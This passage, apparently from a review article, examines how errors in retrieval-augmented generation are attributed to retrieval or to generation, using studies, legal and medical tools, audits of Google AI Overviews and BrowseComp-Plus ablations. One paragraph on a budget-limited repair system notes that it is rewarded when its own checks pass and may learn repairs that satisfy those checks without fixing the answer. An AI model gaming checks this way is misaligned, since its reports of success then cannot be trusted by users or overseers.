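Unlike most such tools, RECTIFY can test its labels by making the suggested change and rerunning the affected questions. Adding a reranker improved all seven answers whose faults RECTIFY had attributed to noisy retrieval. For eight questions that needed evidence on several points, fetching six chunks instead of three improved five answers, left two unchanged and made one worse. The samples are tiny and come from an invented collection of 30 documents, and the same small model, Mistral-7B, both wrote and judged the answers. The idea is still sound, because a label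 that predicts which repair will work is more useful than one that only matches a person's label.

### When the passages are enough

All of these procedures need a definition of enough evidence. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives one that doesn't depend on gold chunks. A question and its passages have sufficient context if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the passages. The passages must support a definite answer, so incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory ones are insufficient. The reader may combine facts but not invent the links between them. For example, a passage saying that Bob's mother was born in New York is insufficient for a question about Bob's birthplace.

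This test can be applied without knowing the right answer, so it works on live questions, but it also means that passages can be sufficient for a wrong answer. If one retrieved page falsely stated that Eliot was born in Coventry and another named the Sherbourne as Coventry's river, the context would be sufficient. A generator that answered "the Sherbourne" would have read its passages correctly, but the log check would still attribute the error to the generator.

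Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the definition. With one worked example in its prompt, it matched human judgments on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases, compared with 81% for checking whether the passages contained the reference answer. The researchers then used Gemini to split three sets of questions by whether the context was sufficient.

The larger models answered correctly in roughly 35–62% of the cases with insufficient context, and also made mistakes when the context was sufficient. The table shows the results for MuSiQue, a set of questions that require two to four facts each. Its last column is a rough calculation from the other two. It assumes that a model given the missing evidence would do as well on the questions with insufficient context as it does on those with sufficient context.

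| Model | Right with sufficient context (%) | Right with insufficient context (%) | Errors with insufficient context that would remain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.4 | 49.5 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 83.4 | 61.4 | 43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0 | 40.4 | 44 |
| Gemma 27B | 23.3 | 10.1 | 85 |

Under the log check, every error with insufficient context would count as a retrieval error. But by this estimate, between a third and most of those errors would still occur with perfect retrieval. The real figures could be quite different, because the questions with insufficient context may be harder in other ways. Finding them requires an experiment that supplies the missing evidence.

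Both of Joren's findings undermine the simple rule. Under the first half of the rule, retrieval caused the error if the evidence is missing and the answer is wrong. But models often answer correctly without the evidence. They may already know the answer, fill a gap in the passages from stored knowledge, work out what an ambiguous question means, or guess correctly between yes and no. So when the evidence is missing and the answer is wrong, the model has usually failed at something else too, such as recalling a fact it needed.

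The second half is that if the evidence was retrieved and the answer is still wrong, the generator caused the error. Joren and colleagues examined such cases. In some, the source contradicted the reference answer, and in others the model failed to combine the facts. In a substantial number, they could not determine the cause.

How often models answer correctly without the evidence depends on the questions. Joren and colleagues built their human-labelled set from questions that depend on their context, and five models got only 8–23% of them right when the context was insufficient.

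The instructions also matter. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was told to answer only from its passages. When the passages were true but off-topic, it declined to answer in all 147 attempts. Without any passages, and with a different instruction, it got 83.7% right, about six points more than with the passages that its retriever normally supplied. For example, it could name Colin Kaepernick's team from memory, but replied that it had too little information when retrieval missed the relevant text. In a log, this would look like a plain retrieval failure, but the answer was in the model's stored knowledge, and a prompt that let the model use it might have been enough to fix the error.

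An automatic judge of whether evidence is sufficient can also attribute errors to the wrong stage. *S2G-RAG* (2026) trains a judge to decide whether a system has gathered enough evidence to stop searching. The judge labels insufficient evidence as sufficient only 6.44% of the time, but it labels sufficient evidence as insufficient 31.60% of the time. That caution makes sense for deciding when to stop, because an extra search does less harm than a wrong answer. If the same judge were used to sort errors, and it did no better on questions that the generator got wrong, it would attribute nearly a third of the generator's errors to retrieval.

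Asking each question again without the passages refines this sorting with little extra work. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) compares the two answers to sort the errors a model makes when it has the passages. On MuSiQue, the baseline model answered 32.1% of questions wrong. For 13.6% of questions, it gave the same wrong answer with and without the passages, and the paper concludes that it ignored them. For another 5.2%, it switched to a wrong answer that appeared in the passages, which suggests that they misled it. The remaining errors, 13.3% of questions, fit neither pattern. A different prompt reduced the first group to 8.1% but increased the second to 7.8%, so additional wrong answers taken from the passages offset part of the gain from making the model use them.

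The first of these labels may be wrong. A model that answers "the Sherbourne" both times might not have used its passages, or the ones about Coventry might have led it to the same wrong answer it would have given without them.

### Claim by claim

Long answers are often partly right, so a single verdict loses most of the information. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) splits both the pipeline's answer and the reference answer into individual claims. A language model then checks each claim for support in the other answer and in the retrieved chunks.

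Claim recall is the share of reference claims that the retrieved chunks contain, and context utilization is the share of those retrieved claims that the answer uses. The claims in the answer are either right or wrong, and the wrong ones are divided into those that come from a relevant chunk (one that also supports at least one reference claim), those that come from an irrelevant chunk, and those that appear in no chunk.

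Ru and colleagues tested eight pipelines on 4,162 questions. The percentages below are for GPT-4 with two retrievers: BM25, which matches keywords, and E5-Mistral, which compares meanings.

| | BM25 | E5-Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Claim recall | 74.0 | 83.5 |
| Context utilization | 61.4 | 60.4 |
| Right claims | 61.0 | 62.0 |
| Wrong, from a relevant chunk | 26.2 | 28.9 |
| Wrong, from an irrelevant chunk | 4.1 | 3.5 |
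| Wrong, in no chunk | 8.7 | 5.7 |

The better retriever found many more of the needed claims, but the share of correct claims in the answers rose by only one percentage point. With the better retriever, GPT-4 invented fewer wrong claims but copied more from relevant chunks. The three other generators showed the same pattern.

The first two rows also show why generator errors can increase after a repair to retrieval. Multiplying them suggests that about 29% of the reference claims reached GPT-4 without appearing in its answer when the retriever was BM25, compared with about 33% for E5-Mistral. These percentages are approximate because the published figures are averages. Someone counting unused evidence would therefore find the same generator at fault more often with E5-Mistral, mainly because it had received more evidence.

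A claim counts as wrong here if the reference answer doesn't support it. If a pipeline correctly named the Anker and added that it flows into the Tame, the addition would count as wrong unless the reference mentioned it. Some of the claims copied from relevant chunks, by far the largest group of wrong claims, may therefore be true but unrequested. Ru and colleagues checked their measures against human judgments of which of two answers was better. The scores correlated with those preferences at 0.62, compared with 0.70 between two annotators. That supports RAGChecker as a measure of quality, but nobody in the study judged whether it had found the source of an error.

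### Repairs on a budget

An unreliable diagnosis could still be useful if it led to repairs that worked better or took less computation. *Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on failed runs by search agents. Its diagnostic model first sets aside answers that are right but in the wrong format, then checks whether the agent had gathered sufficient evidence. If so, it attributes the error to reasoning. Otherwise, it uses the query to determine whether the retriever missed the evidence or the agent searched for the wrong thing. The system then restarts the run from the faulty step with a repair suited to the fault.

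When the diagnosis matched a reference label, the repair produced a right answer in 22.1% of cases, compared with 10.5% when it didn't match. The lower rate is about the same as that of rerunning a failed search from the beginning with no diagnosis, which fixed 7–17% of failures, depending on the agent and the model.

The gap between 22.1% and 10.5% probably overstates the benefit of a correct diagnosis. The reference labels came from Qwen3.5-Plus, a larger model that was also used to train the diagnostic model. Failures that both models diagnose alike may be easier to fix. A fairer comparison applies two repairs to the same failures. On MuSiQue, repairs that followed the diagnosis raised the share of exactly right answers by 11.4 points, while a generic repair raised it by 6.3. So sorting the errors helped here, even though four out of five repairs failed.

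*Diagnosing and Repairing Factual Errors in RAG under Budget Constraints* (Hashemifar, Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result under tighter conditions. The system has no gold documents or reference answer, and it gets one repair per question, with limits of three seconds and six megabytes of extra graphics memory. To diagnose a fault, it checks whether the passages are relevant to the question, whether they support the answer, and whether the relations stated in the answer agree with a database of facts. It then chooses a repair, such as rewording the query, adding a reranker or fetching more passages, and learns over time which repair suits which fault.

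They compared two versions of this system with the plain pipeline and with one that fetched 20 passages for every question, whatever the fault.

| | Claims checked correctly, FEVER (%) | Exact answers, HotpotQA (%) | Seconds per question, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pipeline | 56.3 | 36.2 | 1.52 |
| 20 passages every time | 61.8 | 40.6 | 1.52 |
| Diagnosis, first version | 60.8 | 39.8 | 3.41 |
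| Diagnosis, second version | 61.5 | 40.4 | 2.37 |

The differences in accuracy between the last three rows are too small to mean much, but on HotpotQA the diagnosis took longer without improving accuracy. One weakness may be how the system learns. It is rewarded when its own checks find no fault after a repair, whether or not the answer is right, so it can learn repairs that satisfy the checks without correcting the answer. The check on the question also suits FEVER better than HotpotQA. FEVER consists of claims, which a passage can support or contradict, but it is less clear what it would mean for a passage to support a question.

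## Wrong answers from products in use

People who study a commercial product from outside usually have only the question, the answer and a list of sources. The company that runs the product also has the log, but it has an interest in which stage is blamed for the error.

### Legal research tools

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three products that answer lawyers' questions from legal databases: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They registered 202 questions publicly before running them and graded the answers by hand. Some questions came from bar exams, and others concerned overturned cases or contained a false premise. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it made a false statement, and even a correct answer counted if it cited a source that didn't support it.

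Westlaw hallucinated on a third of the questions and the other two products on more than one in six. All three did better than GPT-4 without documents. Practical Law's rate is low partly because it gave incomplete answers 62% of the time. The table shows the causes the researchers assigned to each product's hallucinations. The columns can add up to more than 100% because an answer could have several causes.

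| Contributing cause (% of hallucinations) | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47 | 20 | 34 |
| Inapplicable authority | 38 | 23 | 34 |
| Reasoning error | 28 | 61 | 49 |
| Agreeing with a false premise | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The products list the documents they retrieve but don't show which passages reach the model. Magesh and colleagues inferred likely causes by comparing the lists with the answers, but write that they could not identify a single point of failure for each hallucination. When asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, for example, Lexis+ AI cited a case about tax court deadlines. The excerpt given to the model may have left out the key information, or the model may have ignored it. The label "inapplicable authority" describes the error without identifying the stage that caused it.

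The boundary between retrieval and reasoning is also unclear. One bar exam question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Practical Law retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the legal issue was negligence. The researchers classified this as poor retrieval, but they suggest that the tool probably didn't work out the legal issue before it searched, which could equally count as a reasoning error.

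Reasoning errors are easier to establish when the cited passage contradicts the answer. Westlaw's answer to one question was that a court had recognised players' property rights in the online game Second Life, but the passage it cited only described an announcement by the game's owner. This evidence is inconclusive, because the researchers suspect that Westlaw may add citations after generating the text. If so, the model may never have received the cited passage as input.

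A second grader agreed with the original grade on 85% of a sample of 48 answers, but those grades recorded only whether an answer was accurate, incomplete or hallucinated, not what caused the error. Lexis+ AI and Practical Law each produced only about 35 hallucinations, so reclassifying one answer would change a figure in the table by about three points. The difference between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw is probably too large to be chance, but Westlaw also wrote much longer answers, which gave its model more opportunities to make reasoning errors.

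A Thomson Reuters executive had said that RAG reduced Westlaw's hallucinations to nearly zero, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. The LexisNexis claim holds only if "hallucination" means citing a document that doesn't exist, which excludes misreading a real case. The test dates from spring 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the products tested appear to be older versions.

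### A judge that never saw the documents

For *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, Kim and Lee (2025) built their own legal pipeline, so they had the log that Magesh and colleagues lacked. They used 1,039 questions that Korean citizens had sent to the finance ministry, and the officials' answers. The retriever fetched 200 legal provisions for each question, and a reranker passed the top 20 to the generator. Kim and Lee tested all twelve combinations of three retrievers, two rerankers and two generators, GPT-4o and the Korean model EXAONE-3.5. Only 11–14% of the answers matched the official's in both conclusion and reasoning.

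GPT-4o then classified the wrong answers by cause. When GPT-4o had also generated the answers, it attributed 71–73% of the errors to misinterpreting the law, 26–28% to retrieval and under 1% to agreeing with the user. Kim and Lee conclude from this that better retrieval alone would not address the main source of GPT-4o's errors.

The retrieval results make that hard to believe. For 52–56% of the questions, none of the provisions the official cited were among the 200 retrieved, so a log check would probably attribute far more than a quarter of the errors to retrieval. The two figures differ because GPT-4o assigned causes from only the question and the two answers, without seeing any retrieved documents. Its prompt defined incorrect retrieval as relying on wrong, irrelevant or non-existent laws. A generator can rely on such laws from its stored knowledge, whatever the retriever returns. It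 can also misinterpret a relevant law that is in its stored knowledge but was not retrieved.

Other results suggest that these labels don't measure retrieval. In one setup, GPT-4o and EXAONE received the same documents, yet when GPT-4o labelled the errors, it attributed 26.5% of its own and 59.9% of EXAONE's to retrieval. Changing the reranker left the share of relevant provisions in the top 20 at about 29%, but the share of EXAONE's errors attributed to retrieval fell to 37.5%.

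Kim and Lee's statistical analysis doesn't rely on these labels. With GPT-4o as the generator, better ranking of the top 20 was associated with fewer wrong answers in all six setups. Finding more of the relevant provisions was associated with significantly fewer correct answers in only two of the twelve setups. Kim and Lee argue that finding more can make answers worse by overloading the generator, but the generator received 20 provisions however many relevant ones were in the list of 200, so extra ones further down could not have overloaded it.

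### Medical answers with an open log

The most detailed evidence in medicine comes from a research pipeline built from commonly used components. For *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts made 80,482 judgments about the pipeline's retrieved passages, citations and answers. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B each answered 200 questions with and without retrieval. Half the questions came from patients, and half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The researchers listed 1,924 facts that good answers would need, and the experts checked which ones appeared at each stage.

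| Measure (%) | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Needed facts found in the 16 retrieved passages | 40.7 | 40.7 |
| Needed facts found in the passages the model cited | 30.6 | 22.1 |
| Cited passages that were relevant | 41.3 | 43.0 |
| Answers judged factual, without retrieval | 68.0 | 39.5 |
| Answers judged factual, with retrieval | 62.0 | 38.5 |

For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. A search about whether poison ivy is contagious returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used some of this material in its answer. GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen because a study it cited had used that dose, although the study didn't address safety. Llama's error began with retrieval, and GPT-4o's looks like a misreading.

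The experts agreed well on which passages were relevant (0.76, corrected for chance) and less well on whether the models' statements were true (0.51).

The answers without retrieval show how much the models could produce from stored knowledge. When the retriever missed the evidence for a needed fact, GPT-4o still included that fact 56.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% without retrieval. Someone checking the logs would attribute the omissions to the retriever, but GPT-4o left out nearly as many of these facts without retrieval. Retrieval lowered Llama's inclusion rate for these facts more, from 46.7% to 39.4%.

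The researchers tested their diagnosis by repairing the pipeline. A model reasoned about each question before writing the search query, and a filter trained on the experts' judgments removed irrelevant passages. On new questions, all nine models tested did better with the repaired pipeline than with the original. This supports the finding that retrieval and the choice of evidence were weaknesses. But the two strongest models did better still with no retrieval, so for them the repair mostly reduced harm that retrieval had caused. On a set of published clinical cases, the original pipeline lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 5.0 points and the repaired one lowered it by 1.0.

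Retrieval also depended on reasoning in the repaired pipeline. In one child's case, the model searched for parvovirus infection, its first guess, and so missed the evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis. The agent that searched for Coventry's river had also based its query on a wrong guess.

Kim and colleagues diagnosed a pipeline they had assembled themselves, so no vendor's reputation depended on the result. They recommend the same stage-by-stage checks for commercial tools such as OpenEvidence. Evaluators have often judged these tools only by their answers or references.

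### Google's account of its own errors

AI Overviews are answers that a version of Google's Gemini model writes at the top of search results. Soon after Google announced their US launch in May 2024, people began sharing strange examples. One overview used a satirical article to answer "How many rocks should I eat?", and another suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

In *AI Overviews*, a blog post about these errors, Google blamed odd queries, satire, forum jokes and a shortage of good pages on some topics. It said that overviews generally don't make things up and had misread web pages in only a small number of cases. Google could see its own logs, but outsiders can't check its explanation because the post gives examples without counting errors by cause.

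Google could also have attributed the rocks answer to the generator. Hardly any serious pages discussed the question, so the retriever had little else to return, and a better generator might have recognised the satire. Google partly accepted this, listing the interpretation of satire as something to improve. It also limited satire and user-written content in overviews and stopped showing overviews for some nonsensical queries. Removing the satirical article would prevent the error whether the retriever was wrong to select it or the generator was wrong to take it literally, so a successful fix wouldn't show which component was at fault.

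Google had a clear interest in attributing the errors to bad web pages. It had promoted AI Overviews as more reliable than chatbots, on the grounds that search results backed up the Overviews' answers. Bad pages undermine that claim less than a model that invents things or misreads good pages.

### Audits from outside

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) come closest to telling whether an error came from a bad source or from misreading the source. They collected 7,583 overviews in spring 2026, split them into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each claim with the cited pages. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7% and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. The other 7.0% did not appear in the pages.

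Claims that contradict the cited sources are the best evidence of misreading. In one overview, the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to its sources, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Claims missing from the pages that the researchers read are harder to interpret because they may come from stored knowledge, an uncited source or a page that the researchers couldn't read. The researchers also left out social media pages, although YouTube, Facebook and Instagram alone account for nearly 13% of the citations.

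Xu and colleagues also scored the credibility of the cited websites and found it largely unrelated to whether the pages supported the claims, so citing more credible websites probably wouldn't be enough to fix unsupported claims. But the audit didn't check whether the claims were true. An overview that accurately repeated a false claim from its source would pass, so the audit can't show what share of wrong answers came from bad sources.

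At the request of The New York Times, the AI company Oumi checked whether AI Overviews were correct and whether their sources supported them. It used questions with known answers from SimpleQA, a test built by OpenAI. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that about 91% of 1,609 overviews answered correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their sources. In the wrong overviews, the sources supported about half of the claims. Many of those claims may have been side details rather than the wrong answer itself, so bad sources didn't necessarily cause half of the errors.

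Two errors from this audit appear in the Times article, which the Miami Herald reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). One overview gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. One of its sources gave no date, another was inexact and the third, a Wikipedia page, gave both years. The sources seem to be the problem, although the model still chose the wrong year. The other overview stated that there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but it linked to a page that listed him.

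The second error looks like a misreading, but the page listed 165 people, and the model may have received only an excerpt that left out Ma's name. In that case, the error would come from how the system selected the text. Webb acknowledges that nobody outside Google knows exactly what text Gemini receives.

Oumi sells tools for building models that check claims, so it benefits from finding unsupported ones. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Errors in SimpleQA matter when attributing wrong answers, because a wrong reference answer can make a correct overview look like a misreading.

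Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, ran a similar audit on 3,611 health questions and graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements that the team could check, far below the 89.0% that Xu and colleagues found. The health questions were harder, and the two teams used different automatic checkers, so the gap doesn't measure how much worse overviews are on health questions.

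Overviews with better-supported statements scored no higher on accuracy and completeness, and those with no citations scored about as well as the rest. Agnoli and colleagues offer three explanations, which could all be true. The sources may be outdated or differ from medical consensus, Gemini may rely mainly on stored knowledge, or the system may write an answer first and then look for matching citations.

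The result is weaker evidence for any of these than it seems. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost, and false statements for only 11%. Checking whether a source supports each statement can't detect what an overview left out, so the two scores might be unrelated even if Gemini relied heavily on its sources.

Agnoli and colleagues write that telling their explanations apart would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without retrieval. Outsiders can only approximate this comparison, because Google uses a customised version of Gemini for AI Overviews.

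## Removing, replacing and perfecting retrieval

Anyone who runs their own pipeline can test it on the same questions with and without retrieval and see which answers change. Researchers call this an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component and leaves the others unchanged.

### Four runs of one question

In a thorough version of the experiment, the model answers each question four times. In the closed-book run, it gets no documents. In the ordinary run, it gets whatever the retriever finds. In the oracle run, the experimenter gives it the documents known to contain the evidence, which for the Middlemarch question would be pages on Eliot's birth and on the Anker. In the last run, the experimenter adds irrelevant passages, or distractors, to the oracle documents.

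| Closed-book | Ordinary | Oracle | Oracle with distractors | What it suggests | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | right | right | The retriever missed the evidence | The model searched badly, or the oracle run made the question easier in some other way |
| wrong | wrong | right | wrong | Irrelevant passages distract the model | The input was too long, whatever it contained |
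| wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | The model can't reason from the evidence | The documents are incomplete, or the reference answer is wrong |
| right | wrong | right | right | The retrieved passages led the model away from a fact it had stored | The closed-book answer was a lucky guess, or the prompt ruled out answers from memory |
| wrong | right | right | right | Retrieval supplied a missing fact | The passages only helped the model recall a stored one |
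| right | right | right | right | The model didn't need retrieval | The developer had trained the model on these very questions |

Chance is another possible explanation for the result in every row unless the experimenter repeats the runs. The choice of distractors also matters, because a page about tractors is presumably easier to ignore than a page about the rivers of Coventry.

### Swapping retrievers in BrowseComp-Plus

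The best-known experiment of this kind uses questions from BrowseComp, an OpenAI test for search agents. Each question lists obscure clues and asks what fits them all. One asks for a publication on bread whose three authors include an assistant professor in West Bengal. On the live web, researchers can't hold the retriever fixed or know which pages it should have found. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) therefore built a closed collection of documents for these questions in *BrowseComp-Plus*. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question and its answer and had it find supporting web pages. Student annotators then spent over 400 hours checking that the pages supported every clue. The final set has 830 questions, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents each, and 100,195 documents in total. Many of these are related to a question but don't help answer it.

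The agents could search repeatedly, and each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents. The researchers compared BM25, the keyword retriever, with Qwen3-Embed-8B, which compares meanings. The closed-book scores come from a later edition of the paper, *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026).

| Right answers (%) | Closed-book | BM25 | Qwen3-Embed-8B | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
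| GPT-5 | 26.18 | 55.90 | 70.12 | – |
| o3 | 19.52 | 49.28 | 63.49 | – |
| Opus 4 | 2.42 | 15.54 | 36.14 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.86 | 14.58 | 35.42 | 93.49 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.96 | 3.49 | 10.36 | 83.25 |

Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 and BM25 with the better retriever adds 55.54 points. As in the imaginary pipeline earlier, the share of that gain credited to each part depends on which part the engineer replaces first.

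| | Points credited to the retriever | Points credited to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever replaced first | 20.84 | 34.70 |
| Model replaced first | 14.22 | 41.32 |

Replacing the model accounts for more of the gain, whichever replacement is made first. The interaction is 70.12 − 55.90 − 35.42 + 14.58 = −6.62 points, so the two replacements together gain less than the sum of their separate gains. If neither replacement ever spoils a right answer, at least 6.6% of questions must be ones that either replacement would fix on its own.

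Whether better retrieval helps a stronger model less depends on how the gain is measured. The better retriever gave GPT-4.1, the weaker model, a larger gain in points, but it removed a larger share of GPT-5's errors (32%, compared with 24% for GPT-4.1).

### Two explanations for GPT-4.1's score

With BM25 as the retriever, GPT-4.1 gets 85.42% of the questions wrong. Giving it the evidence raises its score by 78.91 points, which suggests that the retriever caused nearly all the errors. But keeping BM25 and replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 raises the score by 41.32 points, so the model also seems responsible for about half of them.

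These gains add up to 120.23 points, but only 85.42% of the questions were wrong to begin with. Either repair on its own must therefore fix the same set of at least 34.81% of the questions, even if the repairs also spoiled some right answers. On these questions, an engineer could supply the evidence to show that the retriever caused the error, or swap in GPT-5 to show that the model did.

Replacing the model can fix what looks like a retrieval failure, because the model writes the search queries. GPT-4.1 searched about 10 times per question with BM25 and found 16% of the evidence documents. GPT-5 searched 23 times and found 62%, using the same retriever on the same collection. Someone checking the logs of GPT-4.1's errors would see that the evidence was missing and attribute most of the errors to retrieval. BM25 does have limits, since its top five results contained only 1.2% of the evidence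 when the researchers used the whole question as the query. Evidence recall in a search agent therefore depends on both the retriever and the model.

GPT-5's score may also include memorised answers. No model in the test except o3 and GPT-5 got more than 8% of the questions right without documents, and Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained those two on BrowseComp. GPT-5 leads GPT-4.1 by 41 points when both use BM25 and by 22 points without documents. Subtracting the 22 points from the 41 wouldn't isolate GPT-5's skill at searching, because it might have found some of the memorised answers by searching anyway.

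### What else the oracle changes

Chen and colleagues take the 93.49% as evidence of how much a perfect retriever would help. Annotators reviewed the 54 questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong (6.51%) and confirmed that the documents were enough to answer them, so the researchers attribute these errors to its reasoning. Faulty reasoning could cause more than 54 errors when GPT-4.1 has to search for itself, because oracle context changes several other things besides repairing retrieval.

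The largest difference is that a model given the evidence no longer has to search. Deciding what to look for takes reasoning, and so does noticing that a candidate fits only four of five clues. Qwen3-32B answered 83% of the questions when given the evidence and 10% with the better retriever. Its prompt told it to use the search tool, but it searched less than once per question on average, so on some questions the retriever had no chance to help. It was 25 points behind GPT-4.1 with the better retriever, but only 10 points behind when both were given the evidence. Chen and colleagues conclude that the main weakness of open models like this one is combining reasoning with search.

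Newer models also sometimes fail to retrieve the evidence available to them. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) compares agents that receive a simulator's report directly with agents that have to retrieve it. Having to retrieve it lowered accuracy by 11.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 points for GPT-5.2. Each model skipped the report in more than half of its runs.

Oracle context also removes the wrong candidates. Many publications have a co-author in West Bengal, and an agent that searches will find some of them. In the oracle run, every document supports the right answer because someone who knew that answer chose the documents.

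In BrowseComp-Plus, the oracle run also seems to have given the model more of each document. The search tool returned only the opening of each document, and for 13.5% of the questions, none of the openings contained the answer. When the researchers let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its score with the better retriever rose from 35.42% to 43.61%. Adding a reranker instead raised it to 47.11%. These gains leave most of the gap to the oracle run's 93.49% unexplained.

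Finally, oracle context usually shortens the input, although here it may have lengthened it for GPT-4.1. Six documents of average length from this collection contain over 30,000 words, while nine searches return at most about 23,000 tokens. For Qwen3-32B, the evidence sometimes exceeded the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. This caused 50 of its errors in the oracle run, and a log check would have classified all 50 as generator errors.

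A more targeted repair would keep everything the agent had already retrieved and add only the missing documents, so the model would still have to pick out the evidence from among the distractors. But it wouldn't have to search for the missing documents, so even this repair wouldn't isolate the effect of the retriever.

### The same questions with newer systems

These scores date from August 2025, and current systems do far better. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 with three harnesses that searched the same index of passages. A harness is the software that runs an agent's searches and controls how much of the retrieved text the model receives.

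| Harness | Right answers (%) | Evidence found (%) | Tokens per search | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84.70 | 81.53 | 26,316 | 4.5 |
| OpenResearcher | 91.45 | 89.55 | 3,690 | 12.1 |
| CORE | 94.94 | 94.47 | 3,365 | 16.8 |

GPT-5.4 does about as well by searching as GPT-4.1 did when given the evidence. The two papers used different models to judge the answers, but this probably matters little. The benchmark's leaderboard, published by Tevatron, lists scores from two judges for many of the same systems, and the two scores differ by at most 2.4 points. With the other judge's scores, the interaction calculated above is −7.0 instead of −6.6.

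The first two harnesses rank passages the same way and use the same model, yet their scores differ by almost seven points. The difference comes from the software between the retriever and the model, which an engineer would not test by swapping only retrievers and models.

Early results can make a smaller model look like the main limit on a system's score when a better retriever and harness would raise that score considerably. On the leaderboard in September 2025, Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B scored 34% with BM25 and 44% with Qwen3-Embed-8B. Vuong and colleagues raised the same model's score to 62.6% with a newer retriever and to 80.1% with their full harness. Without any tools, the model answered only 4.6% of the questions, so hardly any of this improvement could come from stored answers.

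Removing a component from a working system can also change the score by a different amount than adding it to a bare one. *When Connectivity Misleads* (2026) gives GPT-6-Luna a map of how sources connect and a way to explore outwards from a promising document. On 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions, the agent scored 93% with both aids, 83% with either one removed and 80% with neither. Removing one aid from the full system therefore lowered the score by ten points, while adding one to the system with neither raised it by only three. With 100 questions, some of this difference could be chance, but a paper that reports only the effect of removing each component doesn't show how much each one helps on its own.

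Retrieval is still a bottleneck in larger collections. On 232 questions about six million Wikipedia articles, GPT-5.4 with the CORE harness scored 51%. On 57 BrowseComp-Plus questions moved to a collection of 553 million documents, it scored 68% even though it found only 20% of the relevant documents. Many web pages repeat the same facts, and an agent can find enough evidence in a fraction of them, so low evidence recall alone doesn't show that the retriever caused an error.

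### Wrong answers with the right documents

If giving the model the evidence fixes retrieval and changes nothing else, any remaining error should come from the generator. Qwen3-32B's 50 overlong inputs are one exception, and others depend on how much text the model receives along with the evidence.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a distractor experiment on six recent models. Each model worked as a financial analyst with a folder of invented documents and tools for searching and reading them. The folder held only the documents needed for the answer in one condition and the whole collection in the other. Each model attempted each of the 41 questions three times per condition.

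| Model | Only the needed documents (% right) | Whole folder (% right) | Whole folder: search budget ran out (% of attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 89.4 | 77.9 | 55 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.4 | 80.5 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 87.0 | 74.0 | 0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 85.2 | 67.5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 82.9 | 78.9 | 20 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 82.9 | 74.0 | 3 |

Every model did worse with the whole folder, but not necessarily because the extra documents distracted it. Fable 5 ran out of its search budget on more than half of the attempts and had to answer with what it had found. It was right 72% of the time in those cases and 87% of the time when it answered before running out, so a larger budget might have closed much of the gap. Gemini-3.1-Pro never ran out and still lost almost 18 points. It may have missed the evidence or misread it among the other documents, and Sánchez writes that it's impossible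 to tell which from the experiment.

Given only the needed documents, all six models answered every two-step question correctly, but they got 55% to 86% of the five-step questions right. This fits a failure to combine facts, although there were only seven five-step questions. The result is also somewhat uncertain because the grader looked for the reference answer within the response, and Sánchez found that several of the study's conclusions were sensitive to this method.

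### More passages, worse answers

A retriever that returns more passages is more likely to include the right one. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, published in June, tested whether the answers improve too. A small pipeline answered 500 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, fetching between two and five passages for each. These are averages over several passage lengths:

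| Passages fetched | Right source found (%) | Answer present in the prompt (%) | Exact answers (%) | Tokens in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6 | 69.9 | 45.5 | 242 |
| 3 | 77.8 | 74.9 | 48.1 | 341 |
| 4 | 80.7 | 77.8 | 40.8 | 425 |
| 5 | 83.4 | 79.6 | 36.7 | 470 |

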